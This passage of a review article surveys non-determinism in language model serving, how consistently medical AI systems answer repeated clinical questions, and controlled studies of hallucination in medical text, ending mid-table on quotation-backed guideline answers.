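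Average accuracy is a poor measure of how much a model's answers change, because answers that become right cancel out answers that become wrong. *Dataset-Level Metrics Attenuate Non-Determinism* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one token at a time. Changing the number format barely moved one model's average score on a set of science questions. But on a question about which trait a boy had most likely inherited, the 8-bit version chose the scar on his cheek, while both 16-bit versions chose his intelligence. The expected answer was his height, so all three versions scored zero and the average did not reflect the difference. A supplier that moves a clinical model to new hardware should therefore compare answers case by case as well as reporting overall accuracy.

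### What repeatable arithmetic costs

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is to make the kernels batch-invariant, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but they were slower than standard kernels. In a separate test on a smaller model, a server took 26 seconds to complete 1,000 short requests with standard kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved version. The lab had not put much effort into making the kernels fast.

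Two widely used open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, soon offered modes based on this idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the SGLang version. Gond and colleagues found that, in this version, one request for repeatable output slows down every request in the batch. Their server generated 931 tokens a second with 11 ordinary requests in progress, but only 415 when one of the 11 required determinism.

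Their alternative, LLM-42, lets the server generate text at full speed and checks it afterwards:

1. The server generates a run of tokens with its normal, slightly variable kernels.
2. For requests that need determinism, it recomputes those tokens in blocks of a fixed size, which fixes the order of addition.
3. If the tokens match, it releases them to the user. If not, it goes back to the last matching token and continues from there.

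Recomputing is fast because a GPU can check many known tokens at once but must generate new ones in sequence. More than half of the requests needed no correction, and requests that don't need determinism skip the check. This method suits a service where only some outputs must be deterministic, such as one that drafts both medication orders and appointment reminders.

*CoRun* (2026) targets busy services where every request needs determinism. It pads batches to fixed sizes so ordinary fast kernels always perform operations in the same order. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of batch-invariant kernels.

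A "deterministic" setting may not cover everything a server does. Servers also split long prompts into pieces and reuse stored calculations from earlier requests, and either can change the order of addition. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested two configurations each of vLLM's and SGLang's deterministic modes. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four matched in every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, all four produced mismatches in every type of test, including the basic test of changing the batch. They compared the scores bit by bit, which is stricter than comparing text because most tiny differences don't change a token. Still, a buyer who needs exact replay should ask for test results on the specific model and configuration.

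Qin and colleagues built a server, Vosti, and used computer-checked proofs to show that its scheduling, stored calculations and kernels preserve the scores. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. Vosti generated text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than either program's standard mode.

Those methods rely on the hardware staying the same. Getting identical results from different types of GPU is harder, because the fast matrix units in each generation round in their own undocumented ways. Cooper and colleagues ran three models on three types of Nvidia GPU. In ordinary BF16, 31% to 100% of the problems in each test gave different text on at least two of the GPUs. LayerCast, Yuan and colleagues' compromise, stores a model in 16 bits but calculates in 32, which reduced the share to 0.51% or less. Cooper and colleagues' system,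 ReproFuse, also calculates in 32 bits, but it avoids the fast matrix units and fixes the order of addition in the model's largest calculations. Its text was identical across the GPUs in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test. In the twelfth, one problem differed by a single token, which did not affect the final answer.

ReproFuse was 1.2 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, but its matrix multiplications were typically 2.4 times slower than those of a version using the fast units when generating text, and 5.6 times slower when reading prompts. The repeatability test covered models of up to 8 billion parameters, each running on a single GPU, so the results may not apply to the much larger models behind commercial services.

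A faster partial fix is to use 32-bit arithmetic only where a flip is likely. Du and colleagues recomputed only the model's final scoring step, and did so when the top two scores were within 0.001 of each other. This added less than 4% to the running time, compared with 38% for running everything in 32 bits. On one type of GPU, it raised the share of outputs that matched between BF16 and FP16 by 22 to 36 percentage points. The benefit disappeared once the batch reached eight requests, so the method is unsuitable for a busy server.

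### A hospital task on a cloud service

Most hospitals rent models through a cloud service and can't choose its kernels. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, measured how much output varied in that situation. Their task was de-identification, or removing names, dates and other identifying details from patient records so that researchers can use them. They used cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital and accessed the models through Amazon's Bedrock service.

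In the main repeat test, several systems each processed the same 10 notes five times. The notes contained 1,758 marked identifiers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at temperature zero and with identical inputs, was fairly stable. In each run it found about 98% of the identifiers and made between 310 and 329 redactions that matched no marked identifier, although some of those were probably real identifiers the annotators had missed.

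A two-model system varied much more. Sonnet removed anything suspicious, and a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, restored text it classified as harmless. The number of unmatched redactions ranged from 116 to 327, depending on how much Opus restored. Missed identifiers, which are the greater danger to privacy, varied less, from 75 to 90.

Palacios and colleagues attribute all of this variation to the cloud infrastructure. That is plausible for Sonnet alone, but too strong for the two-model system. Opus 4.8 does not accept a temperature setting on Bedrock, so they could not rule out ordinary sampling as a cause.

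Another of their experiments avoids this problem because it used Sonnet for both steps. Sonnet redacted all 100 notes and then searched its own output for anything it had missed. Over three runs, unmatched redactions ranged from 532 to 1,524, whereas the results of a single pass hardly changed. Three runs are too few to estimate the spread well, and the researchers do not establish its cause, but it fits the mechanism described above. Any small difference in the first output changes the input to the second step, which rewrote the text freely and can therefore make the difference much larger.

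The researchers could not have removed the variation themselves, because the Bedrock interface they used offers no way to fix the random seed (the starting value for random choices) and a supplier can update a model there without changing its identifier. A hospital that needs the same output next year would have to run a fixed copy of a model on its own hardware or get a contractual guarantee.

### What determinism is good for

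Determinism is most clearly useful in testing and debugging. If an AI scribe inserts a wrong drug into a note, an engineer with a deterministic system can reproduce the error, change one part of the prompt and see whether the error disappears. Without determinism, the error may disappear only because the server was less busy. Developers also need determinism to distinguish real changes in behaviour after a software update from numerical noise.

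Another common argument for reproducible outputs is auditing, and Cooper and colleagues list healthcare among the industries that must be able to replay a model's exact response. For many investigations, a saved copy of the original output would be enough and much cheaper. Replay also lets investigators verify that a particular model produced that output and test what would have happened with a different input. It requires the exact model version, number format, software and settings, and the full prompt, including any text the software adds. Replay can work at temperatures above zero, because a fixed seed makes the random choices repeatable if the scores are identical. For a robot that uses flow matching, engineers would also have to reproduce the random starting noise and the camera images.

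Qin and colleagues note that a system can fully meet their definition of determinism and still produce the wrong output. In one case from the blood-thinner example, the same wrong word appeared on every run. Palacios and colleagues encountered a milder version of this problem when they ran their two-model system three times and kept only the redactions that appeared in at least two runs. This vote did not help, because the runs tended to contain the same unnecessary redactions.

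Determinism can even hide signs that the model is unsure. When "restart" and "hold" are nearly tied, an ordinary server may give different answers on different days, which could alert someone to the uncertainty. A deterministic server gives the same answer each time, so developers have to inspect the scores or deliberately sample several answers to detect it.

It also does not stop small changes in the input from changing the output. Cooper and colleagues found this by accident. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 includes the current date, and when their tests ran past midnight, the new date alone changed the output on up to 37.6% of problems.

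## Repeated runs in medicine: does the same patient get the same answer?

Researchers test whether output variability could change a patient's treatment by giving a model the same case several times and comparing its decisions. Some have found almost perfect agreement, but in one experiment a model's orders varied between runs on every task where it placed any. The results differ partly because the studies count disagreement in different ways.

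### Counting disagreement over five runs

Suppose a model answers the earlier blood-thinner question five times, and three runs recommend "restart" while two recommend "hold". The share of identical recommendations is the fraction of runs that give the most common answer, here 3/5 or 0.6. Decision entropy measures how evenly the runs split. If $q_i$ is the share of runs that give answer $i$, then

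$$H = -\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i$$

For a two-way choice, $H$ is 0 when every run gives the same answer and 1 when the runs split evenly. Pairwise disagreement is the share of pairs of runs that give different answers. Five runs form ten pairs, and six of those combine a "restart" with a "hold", so pairwise disagreement is 0.6.

| Five runs | Share identical | Decision entropy | Pairwise disagreement |
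|---|---|---|---|
| 5 restart | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 restart, 1 hold | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.4 |
| 3 restart, 2 hold | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.6 |

Many studies instead report how many cases diverged at least once. That figure rises with the number of runs, because each extra run is another chance to catch a rare answer. If a model recommends "hold" in 10% of runs and gives one other answer in the rest, both answers will appear 18% of the time in two runs, 41% in five and 65% in ten. Expected pairwise disagreement stays at 18% (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) because it always compares two runs at a time, and extra runs only make the estimate more precise.

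### Similar text, different decision

Free-text answers need a measure that ignores harmless rewording. Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, of language models, propose one set of scores for meaning and another for the model's internal probabilities. Semantic repeatability turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averages the similarity of every pair. Internal repeatability is

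$$1 - \frac{\bar{H}}{\log_2 k}$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities and $k$ is the number of tokens it may choose from, 30 in this study. A score of 1 means the model was certain of every word. Despite its name, the internal score does not compare one run with another, so a model that was equally unsure every time would score low. Two matching reproducibility scores compare answers to differently worded prompts, each of which asks for a different style of reasoning.

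Shyr and colleagues ran three models on 518 medical exam questions and 90 real rare-disease cases, 100 times with each of five prompts. The scores varied less across prompts for the rare-disease cases than for the exam questions, perhaps because unfamiliar cases led the models to fall back on generic reasoning. For GPT-4 on the exam questions, correct and incorrect diagnoses were similarly repeatable under four of the five prompts, so repeatability was a poor guide to whether a diagnosis was right.

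Similarity scores can also miss the difference that matters most. Two long answers may share nearly every sentence, but one says "restart" and the other "hold". Buskila (2026), in *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering*, put 100 consumer health questions to five models ten times each at a temperature of 0.2. Between 76% and 99% of each model's answers had unique wording, yet their average similarity in meaning was 0.94 to 0.97. The same kind of score was about 0.85 between the models' answers and reference answers, even for a model that an AI grader gave only 0.45 out of 1 for correctness. Because poorly graded answers can score that high, a similarity of 0.95 between repeated answers does not rule out a change in the advice.

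### Judgement calls in hospital

A yes-or-no decision avoids this problem. In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) wrote four short cases in which guidelines leave room for judgement. They asked six systems about each case five times, in fresh conversations on the products' public websites. One of the six, OpenEvidence, specialises in medicine. The others were general models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 and two from OpenAI, GPT-4o and GPT-o1.

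| Decision | Majority recommendations | Systems with five identical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Transfuse a heart-failure patient just below the usual blood-count threshold? | 4 transfuse, 2 observe | 2 of 6 |
| Restart a blood thinner after a bleeding ulcer? | 3 restart, 3 hold | 2 of 6 |
| Discharge a patient whose kidney test has worsened slightly? | 3 discharge, 3 delay | 4 of 6 |
| Give a short-acting blood thinner around a procedure? | 1 yes, 5 no | 4 of 6 |

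The systems disagreed with one another on every case. Of the 24 combinations of system and case, 12 gave the same answer all five times, six gave a different answer once, and six split three to two. The three-to-two splits had a consistency of 0.60, the lowest in the study and the lowest possible when a question with two answers is asked five times.

The ulcer case closely resembles the blood-thinner example. The patient had an irregular heartbeat and an earlier mini-stroke, and doctors had just sealed the bleeding vessel. Restarting the blood thinner risked another bleed, while waiting risked a stroke. GPT-o1 and Grok 3 each split three to two over five runs. Every time, OpenEvidence recommended restarting, but it was the only system that did not mention the stroke risk. In the kidney case, Gemini recommended delaying discharge and misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury on all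 five runs.

A year later, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, found much steadier answers. They gave 12 models 50 ethical dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily, and asked about each ten times at temperature 1. For 11 of the 12 models, the median decision entropy was zero, so all ten answers matched in at least half of the cases. Twenty-five physicians answered the same questions once each, and their median entropy was 0.855, which corresponds to an 18-to-7 split.

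The study measured how much physicians differed from one another and how much each model's answers varied across repeated runs. It did not ask any physician the same question ten times, so it does not show that a model is more consistent than an individual doctor.

Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026), in *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, also found less variation in models than in physicians. They used a 2017 survey in which 137 physicians rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to discuss services such as cancer screening or diet advice during a visit. Across four scenarios, the physicians' ratings had a median standard deviation of 0.77 to 1.39, compared with 0.40 to 0.55 for seven models. The researchers gave each model 137 invented physician profiles with different ages, sexes and experience, so these were not identical reruns. The result shows that changing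 the profile moved a model's ratings less than real physicians differ. The narrower spread did not mean better priorities. On some lifestyle services that divided the physicians, 38% of physicians gave a high rating, compared with 8.8% of the simulated physicians.

### Why the studies disagree

The amount of information in the cases may explain the gap between Landon's results and Chandak's better than difficulty does. Difficulty alone cannot explain it, since both teams chose cases without a single right answer. Landon's cases were a few lines long, like a busy doctor's query. Chandak's stated the patient's or family's wishes and ruled out easy third options, which gave a model more to base its choice on.

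The choice of measure also explains some of the difference between Chandak's and Landon's results. The median can be zero even when a minority of cases are unstable, and a typical model in Chandak's study gave at least nine matching answers out of ten on 82% of the dilemmas. Two of Landon's six systems, GPT-o1 and OpenEvidence, would also have a median of zero by this measure, but the other four would not, so part of the difference is real.

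Landon's team used consumer websites, where the user cannot see the temperature, the hidden instructions or the exact model version. Chandak's team set the temperature high enough to allow plenty of random variation. Their results were still steady, which suggests that in most cases these models gave one option a much higher probability than the others.

Newer models still give inconsistent answers on some tasks. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the most consistent models in Chandak's study. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (2026) tested both on treatment recommendations for 107 patients with cancers of the liver, pancreas or bile ducts. GPT-5.2's repeat answers differed from its first answer 22.7% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro's did so 12.8% of the time. The older GPT-4o changed its answers most often, at 30.2%, but it agreed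 with the hospital's specialist team on 72.9% of patients, compared with 67.3% for Gemini 3 Pro.

A newer model can be less consistent than an older one because it makes fewer consistent errors. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (2026) tested many versions ten times on each of 45 cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave both right and wrong advice on 11% of cases, and o4-mini-high on 44%. But GPT-3.5 Turbo was wrong all ten times on 49% of cases, compared with 9% for o4-mini-high. GPT-4.5 showed no variation.

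Consistency varies widely across cancer studies. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (2026), a systematic review, cites one study in which only 32% of ChatGPT's answers about breast cancer patients were fully consistent, and another in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent on every head and neck case. In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* (2026), three runs agreed completely in 61 of 90 comparisons. A consistency figure for one kind of cancer may therefore not hold for another.

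The newest products still change their advice occasionally. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, asked three of them the same 150 questions about breathing problems twice in July 2026. Physicians judged that both answers would lead a patient to do the same thing for 94.0% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 89.3% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.7% with Grok 4.1. The two answers contradicted each other outright on one, three and five questions respectively. A pair of unsafe answers counted as consistent if both gave the same advice.

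The two rounds were about ten days apart, so a product update could have caused some of the changes. A longer delay makes this problem worse. *Diagnostic Performance and Workup Efficiency of Large Language Models in Secondary Hypertension* (2026) ran each case only once, in February 2026. The team declined to add repeat runs months later because they could not have separated random variation from changes to the models.

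### When the output is an order

An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks in other software, can order a test or a drug directly, so differences between its runs may affect what happens to the patient as well as what a doctor reads. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, measured these differences with MedAgentBench, a benchmark that simulates a hospital's electronic record system. The tasks included recording a blood pressure, making a referral and ordering magnesium if a patient's latest level was low.

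The researchers ran 50 tasks five times each on two small open models at two temperatures, for 1,000 runs in total. They compared the orders the agent placed, including where it sent them. Their main analysis covers only tasks in which at least one of the five runs placed an order, because a model that never orders anything cannot vary its orders.

| Tasks out of 50 | Qwen3-4B, temp. 0.05 | Qwen3-4B, temp. 0.7 | Llama-3.1-8B, temp. 0.05 | Llama-3.1-8B, temp. 0.7 |
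|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any run placed an order | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed at least once | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Order missing on some runs | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Orders went to different addresses | 3 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Clinical content differed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Pass-or-fail verdict changed | 0 | 0 | 8 | 21 |
| *Average pairwise disagreement* | *0.08* | *0.29* | *0.33* | *0.78* |

For Llama at temperature 0.7, all 43 tasks with orders diverged, and two runs of the same task produced different orders 78% of the time on average.

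In 26 of those tasks, the agent placed an order on some runs and none on others. Across these 26 tasks, 72 runs had no order, and in 61 of them the agent declared the task finished. The transcripts of those 61 runs show no error message. Ordering nothing was sometimes correct, because three of the five task types call for an order only if a test result is abnormal, missing or out of date. But the patient's data was the same on every run of a task, so the correct action was too.

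In 28 tasks, the orders or entries differed in clinical content, such as a code, a recorded value, a drug or a dose. For a patient with a blood pressure of 118/77, one run filed "118/77" under the code for the upper number, another filed 118 under the code for the lower number, and a third filed 77 under the code for the lower number. A clinician who saw only the second entry would think the patient's lower pressure was alarmingly high.

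The benchmark's scores did not show much of this variation. In 22 of the 43 tasks, all five runs were marked as failures even though their orders differed. The benchmark also returned a success message whenever an order's format was readable. When Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the same order to the two addresses the agents had used, the record server accepted it at one and rejected it at the other. An agent that chose the wrong address therefore never received the error message that might have led it to try again.

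These rates can't be assumed to hold for the agents a hospital might buy today. The models had 4 and 8 billion parameters and were compressed to four bits per parameter to run on a single consumer graphics card. Llama passed only 18% of its runs at the higher temperature. The experiment shows that weak agents fail in inconsistent ways, but no task both passed on every run and varied in clinical content, so it doesn't show that capable agents succeed inconsistently.

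Compression affected how the agent failed more than how often it failed. When Qwen ran at eight bits instead of four, all ten tasks that had diverged at temperature 0.7 diverged again. The agent no longer used the wrong address, but it omitted orders in some runs of each of the ten tasks.

The software around the models was also out of date. It required agents to write raw web requests, and many failures came from mistakes in those requests. A newer version of MedAgentBench supplies tools that write these requests, and GPT-4.1 completed 91% of tasks with it. Nobody has yet published the same order-by-order comparison for that version, and a higher success rate alone would not show that the remaining failures are stable.

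### Patients near a cut-off

Repeated runs can give different answers when software turns a model's probability into a yes or no. In Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, models used students' scores on anxiety and other questionnaires to estimate the probability that each student would screen positive on a separate depression questionnaire. The software counted a probability of 0.5 or more as positive.

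GPT-5.4 mini gave inconsistent results for 23.6% of 2,258 students over ten identical calls per student, and Gemini 3 Flash did so for 1.5%. On a single call, their accuracy was almost identical, at 77.4% and 77.5%. GPT's prompt contained two worked examples and Gemini's four, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model.

GPT was most inconsistent near the cut-off. All 47 students whose median probability lay within 0.05 of it received inconsistent results, compared with 51 of the 1,497 students at least 0.20 away. Gemini produced no median within 0.05 of the cut-off, which probably explains much of its stability. Lowering GPT's temperature from 0.1 to 0 made little difference. In a sample of 400 students, five calls gave inconsistent results for 16.5% at 0.1 and 15.5% at 0. Inconsistency rose from 16.5% over five calls to 23.6% over ten, as one would expect from a measure that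 counts any divergence.

A hospital could avoid this instability by using a conventional statistical model such as logistic regression, which always gives the same result for the same numbers. Yang and colleagues found that logistic regression ranked the students by risk slightly more accurately than either language model.

### The same symptoms in a different context

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service for health questions, in January 2026. The company reported about 40 million daily users within weeks, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the service's advice depended on details that should not matter. The researchers wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions, varying the patient's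 race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether family or friends played down the symptoms. They submitted each version only once, so the 960 responses measure sensitivity to context but not whether the same prompt gets the same answer each time.

In borderline cases, where two levels of urgency were reasonable, reassuring remarks from family or friends clearly affected the recommendation, which shifted in 13.3% of responses with a remark and 3.3% without one. Most of the shifted answers were still clinically acceptable. Race and sex had no significant effect, but the test was too small to rule out an important one. The true difference in under-triage between Black and white patients could be anywhere from about −8 to +14 percentage points.

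A more alarming change occurred in the case of a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The service showed its crisis-line banner in all 16 versions without test results, but in none of the 16 that added normal blood test results. Random variation could not plausibly explain this difference. Normal blood tests do not make suicidal thoughts less dangerous, so the banner should have appeared every time.

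The service also advised patients to be seen within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses to cases that required emergency care. This widely reported 52% error rate comes from only two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Of the 33 errors, 28 were among the 32 asthma responses, so asking again about the asthma patient would probably have produced the same unsafe advice. In a separate check of 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke, the service never recommended too little urgency.

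### When variation is useful

Some variation reflects questions medicine has not settled. Doctors differ over when to restart a blood thinner after a bleeding ulcer, so answers that split three to two across five runs may fairly reflect that disagreement. But a doctor who asks once sees only one of those answers. Landon and colleagues report no explicit mention of the uncertainty in any system's answers to the four cases.

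Even when a model gives the same answer on every run, physicians may disagree about that answer. Chandak and colleagues found essentially no relationship between how much a model varied on a dilemma and how much the physicians disagreed about it (average correlation −0.005). A model's written answers often mentioned the values on both sides, yet it kept choosing the same side. If a hospital relied on one such model, every patient with the same dilemma would get the same recommendation, whereas patients who see different physicians may hear different views.

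Asking several models can reveal disagreement that repeating one model would miss, as it did in all four of Landon's cases. Repeating one model is more useful when its answers vary for a reason a clinician can act on. In the questionnaire study, the students with inconsistent results were mostly near the cut-off, and a counsellor might reasonably want to assess them in person. Some methods for detecting bad outputs rely on this kind of inconsistency.

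Variation has no such benefit when an agent files a blood pressure under the wrong code or forgets a referral, because those tasks have a right answer. For a judgement call, a single reply that sets out both options and their risks would help a doctor more than a random draw between them. The best choice may also depend on facts missing from the question, and Landon and colleagues suggest testing systems that read the patient's record and ask for clarification before making a recommendation.

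## Controlled tests of invented facts in medical text

Repeated runs can show that a model's answers differ, but researchers need tasks with known correct answers to measure how often those answers are false. In such tests of medical text, hallucination rates range from about 1% to more than 80%. Much of that range comes from differences in how teams built their tests and what they counted as hallucinations.

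### False details planted in the question

Researchers can test models with invented details, which they know in advance to be false. A team at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, created 300 patient cases that each contained one invented laboratory test, physical or X-ray sign, or disease. Physicians checked the cases. The team gave the cases to six models and counted how often a model accepted the invented detail and elaborated on it, for example by explaining what the result of a non-existent test meant.

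The models repeated or expanded on invented facts in 50% to 82% of answers, with a mean of 66%. Adding a cautionary instruction to the prompt cut the mean to 44%. The rate for GPT-4o, the best performer, fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference. According to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025), the researchers concluded that simple prompts reduce the risk but do not eliminate it.

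These rates measure how often a model repeats a planted detail, not how often it invents a disease unprompted. A model that repeats the detail is faithful to its input but factually wrong, as in the earlier penicillin example. The test matters to hospitals because real records contain wrong entries, and a model that explains a false entry makes it look better established than it is.

In February 2026, a study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, also from Mount Sinai, placed false claims in realistic discharge notes. One note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk. Models accepted the false claims in nearly half of the tests with discharge notes, but in about 9% of those with health myths from social media. The formal style of a hospital note may make models more likely to accept a claim, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of style, because the two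 sets contained different claims and the training data probably includes many pages debunking popular myths.

### General models against medical ones

Kim and colleagues, whose definition of medical hallucination appeared earlier, compared 11 models on seven tasks in a November 2025 revision of their paper. The tasks come from a benchmark called Med-HALT. Three of them test reasoning:

- The prompt presents a randomly chosen answer as correct, and the model has to judge it.
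- None of the options in a multiple-choice question is right, and the model has to notice.
- The question itself is nonsense.

The other four test whether a model remembers published research, for example by asking for an article's title given its ID number in PubMed, a database of medical papers. Those numbers are like the birthdays in the singleton argument, because a model can't work them out from medical knowledge. A model could do badly on these tasks and still give sound advice about a patient.

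The median share of answers without a hallucination was 76.6% across the seven general-purpose models and 51.3% across the four models specialised for medicine. The reported test statistic implies that the general-purpose model did better in 27 of the 28 possible pairings of a general-purpose model with a medical one.

Kim and colleagues conclude that safety comes from broad knowledge and reasoning ability, not from narrow medical training. But their comparison can't separate these factors from the models' age and size. In the paper's first version, from March 2025, all three medical models were adaptations of Meta's early LLaMA models, while the general-purpose models included OpenAI's o1-preview and Google's Gemini 2.0. Researchers would have to test the same model before and after medical training to isolate its effect. The result is still useful to buyers because it shows that a medical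 label doesn't guarantee fewer hallucinations.

Asking models to reason step by step significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy, for example, rose from 87.6% to more than 97%. In the first version, the researchers only added "Let's think step by step" to each question. They argue that written reasoning lets a model check its own work, but the experiment doesn't show why scores improved.

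The first version's scoring also rewarded guessing. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 0.25. By the formula that Kalai and colleagues proposed, a penalty that small discourages only guesses with less than a 20% chance of being right. A blind guess among four options has a 25% chance, so on average it would score higher than abstaining, which scored zero.

Physicians who audited the remaining hallucinations attributed 64% to 72% of them to mistakes about cause or timing rather than missing knowledge. If that is right, giving the models more medical facts would fix only a minority of the errors. But doctors don't classify such errors consistently. In the first version, seven annotators with medical training labelled model answers about 20 published hospital cases. The overlap between pairs of annotators' labels averaged 0.27 for hallucination type and 0.35 for risk level, on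 a scale where 1 is full agreement.

For example, three annotators each objected to something different in GPT-4o's timeline of a patient's illness. One noticed that it left out a stomach bypass operation crucial to the diagnosis, another that it ignored the timing of two visits to the doctor, and the third that it gave the wrong dates for findings. The missing operation is an omission by the definition used here, but the annotator recorded it as a hallucination.

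### A survey with a misleading headline

Kim and colleagues also surveyed people who work in medicine and research, from September to December 2024, and analysed 70 complete responses. They report that 91.8% of respondents had encountered medical hallucinations and that 84.7% considered them capable of harming patients.

The paper calls this a survey of clinicians, but only 23 of the 75 respondents were physicians, while 29 were medical researchers and 15 were data scientists or analysts. People who had seen a hallucination may also have been more willing to answer the survey's 31 questions.

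Neither 84.7% nor 91.8% corresponds to a whole number of people out of 70, so both must have denominators other than 70. The first matches 50 out of 59. In the paper's first version, 59 people rated the impact of hallucinations from 1 (none) to 5 (very high), and 50 of them chose 2 or more. If the 84.7% comes from that question, it includes 22 people who rated the impact low and only seven who rated it high or very high. The 91.8% would match 56 out of 61, but in the first version, the number of people who had encountered hallucinations was 37.

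The survey is reasonable evidence that people who use these tools professionally encounter hallucinations, but it can't show how often hallucinations occur or how many patients they affect. Most respondents (51) said they checked doubtful outputs against other sources.

### Sentence by sentence in consultation notes

Consultation notes are a more ordinary test because nobody is trying to mislead the model. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had a model write 450 notes from consultation transcripts, using 18 versions of the prompts and workflow. Clinicians compared the notes with the transcripts and graded an error as major if it could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected.

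| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (17% of omissions) |

Omissions outnumbered hallucinations by nine to one. The two rates understate this gap because the transcripts contained almost four times as many sentences as the notes. A hallucination was more likely to be serious, but major omissions were still more than three times as common as major hallucinations.

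The 1.47% hallucination rate is per sentence. The notes averaged 29 sentences, so there was one hallucination for every 2.4 notes and one major hallucination for every 5.4. Respan, a software company, says hallucinations are concentrated in the plan section. An error there could be particularly harmful, because the plan sets out what the next clinician should do.

All seven authors list an affiliation with Tortus AI, a London company that makes an AI scribe, and one also works for an NHS hospital trust. The company therefore had an interest in a low hallucination figure, but the paper also reports the less flattering omission counts. The totals pool all 18 versions, including ones the researchers later improved, so they don't describe the finished product.

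### Whether an inference is an invention

A clinician who compares a note with a transcript has to decide how to treat statements that nobody made but that follow from what people said. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) measured how much this decision matters in *Beyond Literal Summarization*. They work for Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software, so they too have an interest in the answer.

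In one study, researchers generated notes from 100 anonymised consultations and had a language model judge every claim. When they told the judge to flag anything the transcript didn't explicitly state, the average hallucination rate was 35.2%. When they told it to accept synonyms, standard phrases and medically reasonable inferences, and gave it access to a medical knowledge base, the rate for the same notes fell to 9.1%. Human annotators arrived at 10.4%.

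The literal judge wrongly flagged some wording that no clinician would call a hallucination. It flagged "lisinopril" because the patient had used the brand name, Zestril, and "nausea without emesis" because he had said "no vomiting".

Other cases are harder to judge. The patient had burning stomach pain and had taken ibuprofen daily for six months. The doctor ordered a test for a bacterium that can cause ulcers but never diagnosed an ulcer. The note lists "Peptic ulcer disease" as the assessment, without "possible" or "suspected". It also includes a suggested referral to a specialist if the symptoms persist, which the doctor never mentioned. Under the looser rule, both the diagnosis and the referral count as supported.

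That rule is too lenient for a medical record, because readers will assume the treating doctor made an inferred diagnosis such as the hepatic encephalopathy. The inference may be good, and a doctor may well want the software to suggest it, but the doctor should see that it is a suggestion before signing the note.

The same note contains an error that looks like a routine translation into medical language. The patient said he had smoked for about fifteen years, but the note records a "15 pack-year history". One pack-year is 20 cigarettes a day for a year, and nobody had asked how many he smoked. US guidelines recommend lung cancer screening for many people of his age with at least 20 pack-years. If he had smoked a pack and a half a day, his true figure would be about 22, and the note would wrongly put him below the threshold.

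The close match between 9.1% and 10.4% is also weaker support for the looser rule than it seems, because two averages can agree even if the judge and the annotators flag different claims. Counting unsupported statements, clinical inferences and simple rewording separately would be more informative and would let a hospital decide which inferences it accepts.

### Quotations that cover only part of a claim

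Readers could settle many of these disputes quickly if each claim came with the sentence that supports it. In September 2026, Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested whether models can supply these sentences (*Verifiable by Construction*, 2026). They gave 14 models 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes, along with relevant sections of four US clinical guidelines, and required a word-for-word quotation after every clinical claim.

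The researchers then checked each claim in stages. A program confirmed that the quotation appeared in the guideline, allowing for small differences in formatting. A language model judged whether the quotation supported the whole claim, part of it or none of it. For claims with only partial support, another step searched the guideline sections for the missing evidence. The table shows results for six of the models, as a share of all their claims.

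| Model | Had a genuine quotation | Quotation supported the whole claim | Supported after a further search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
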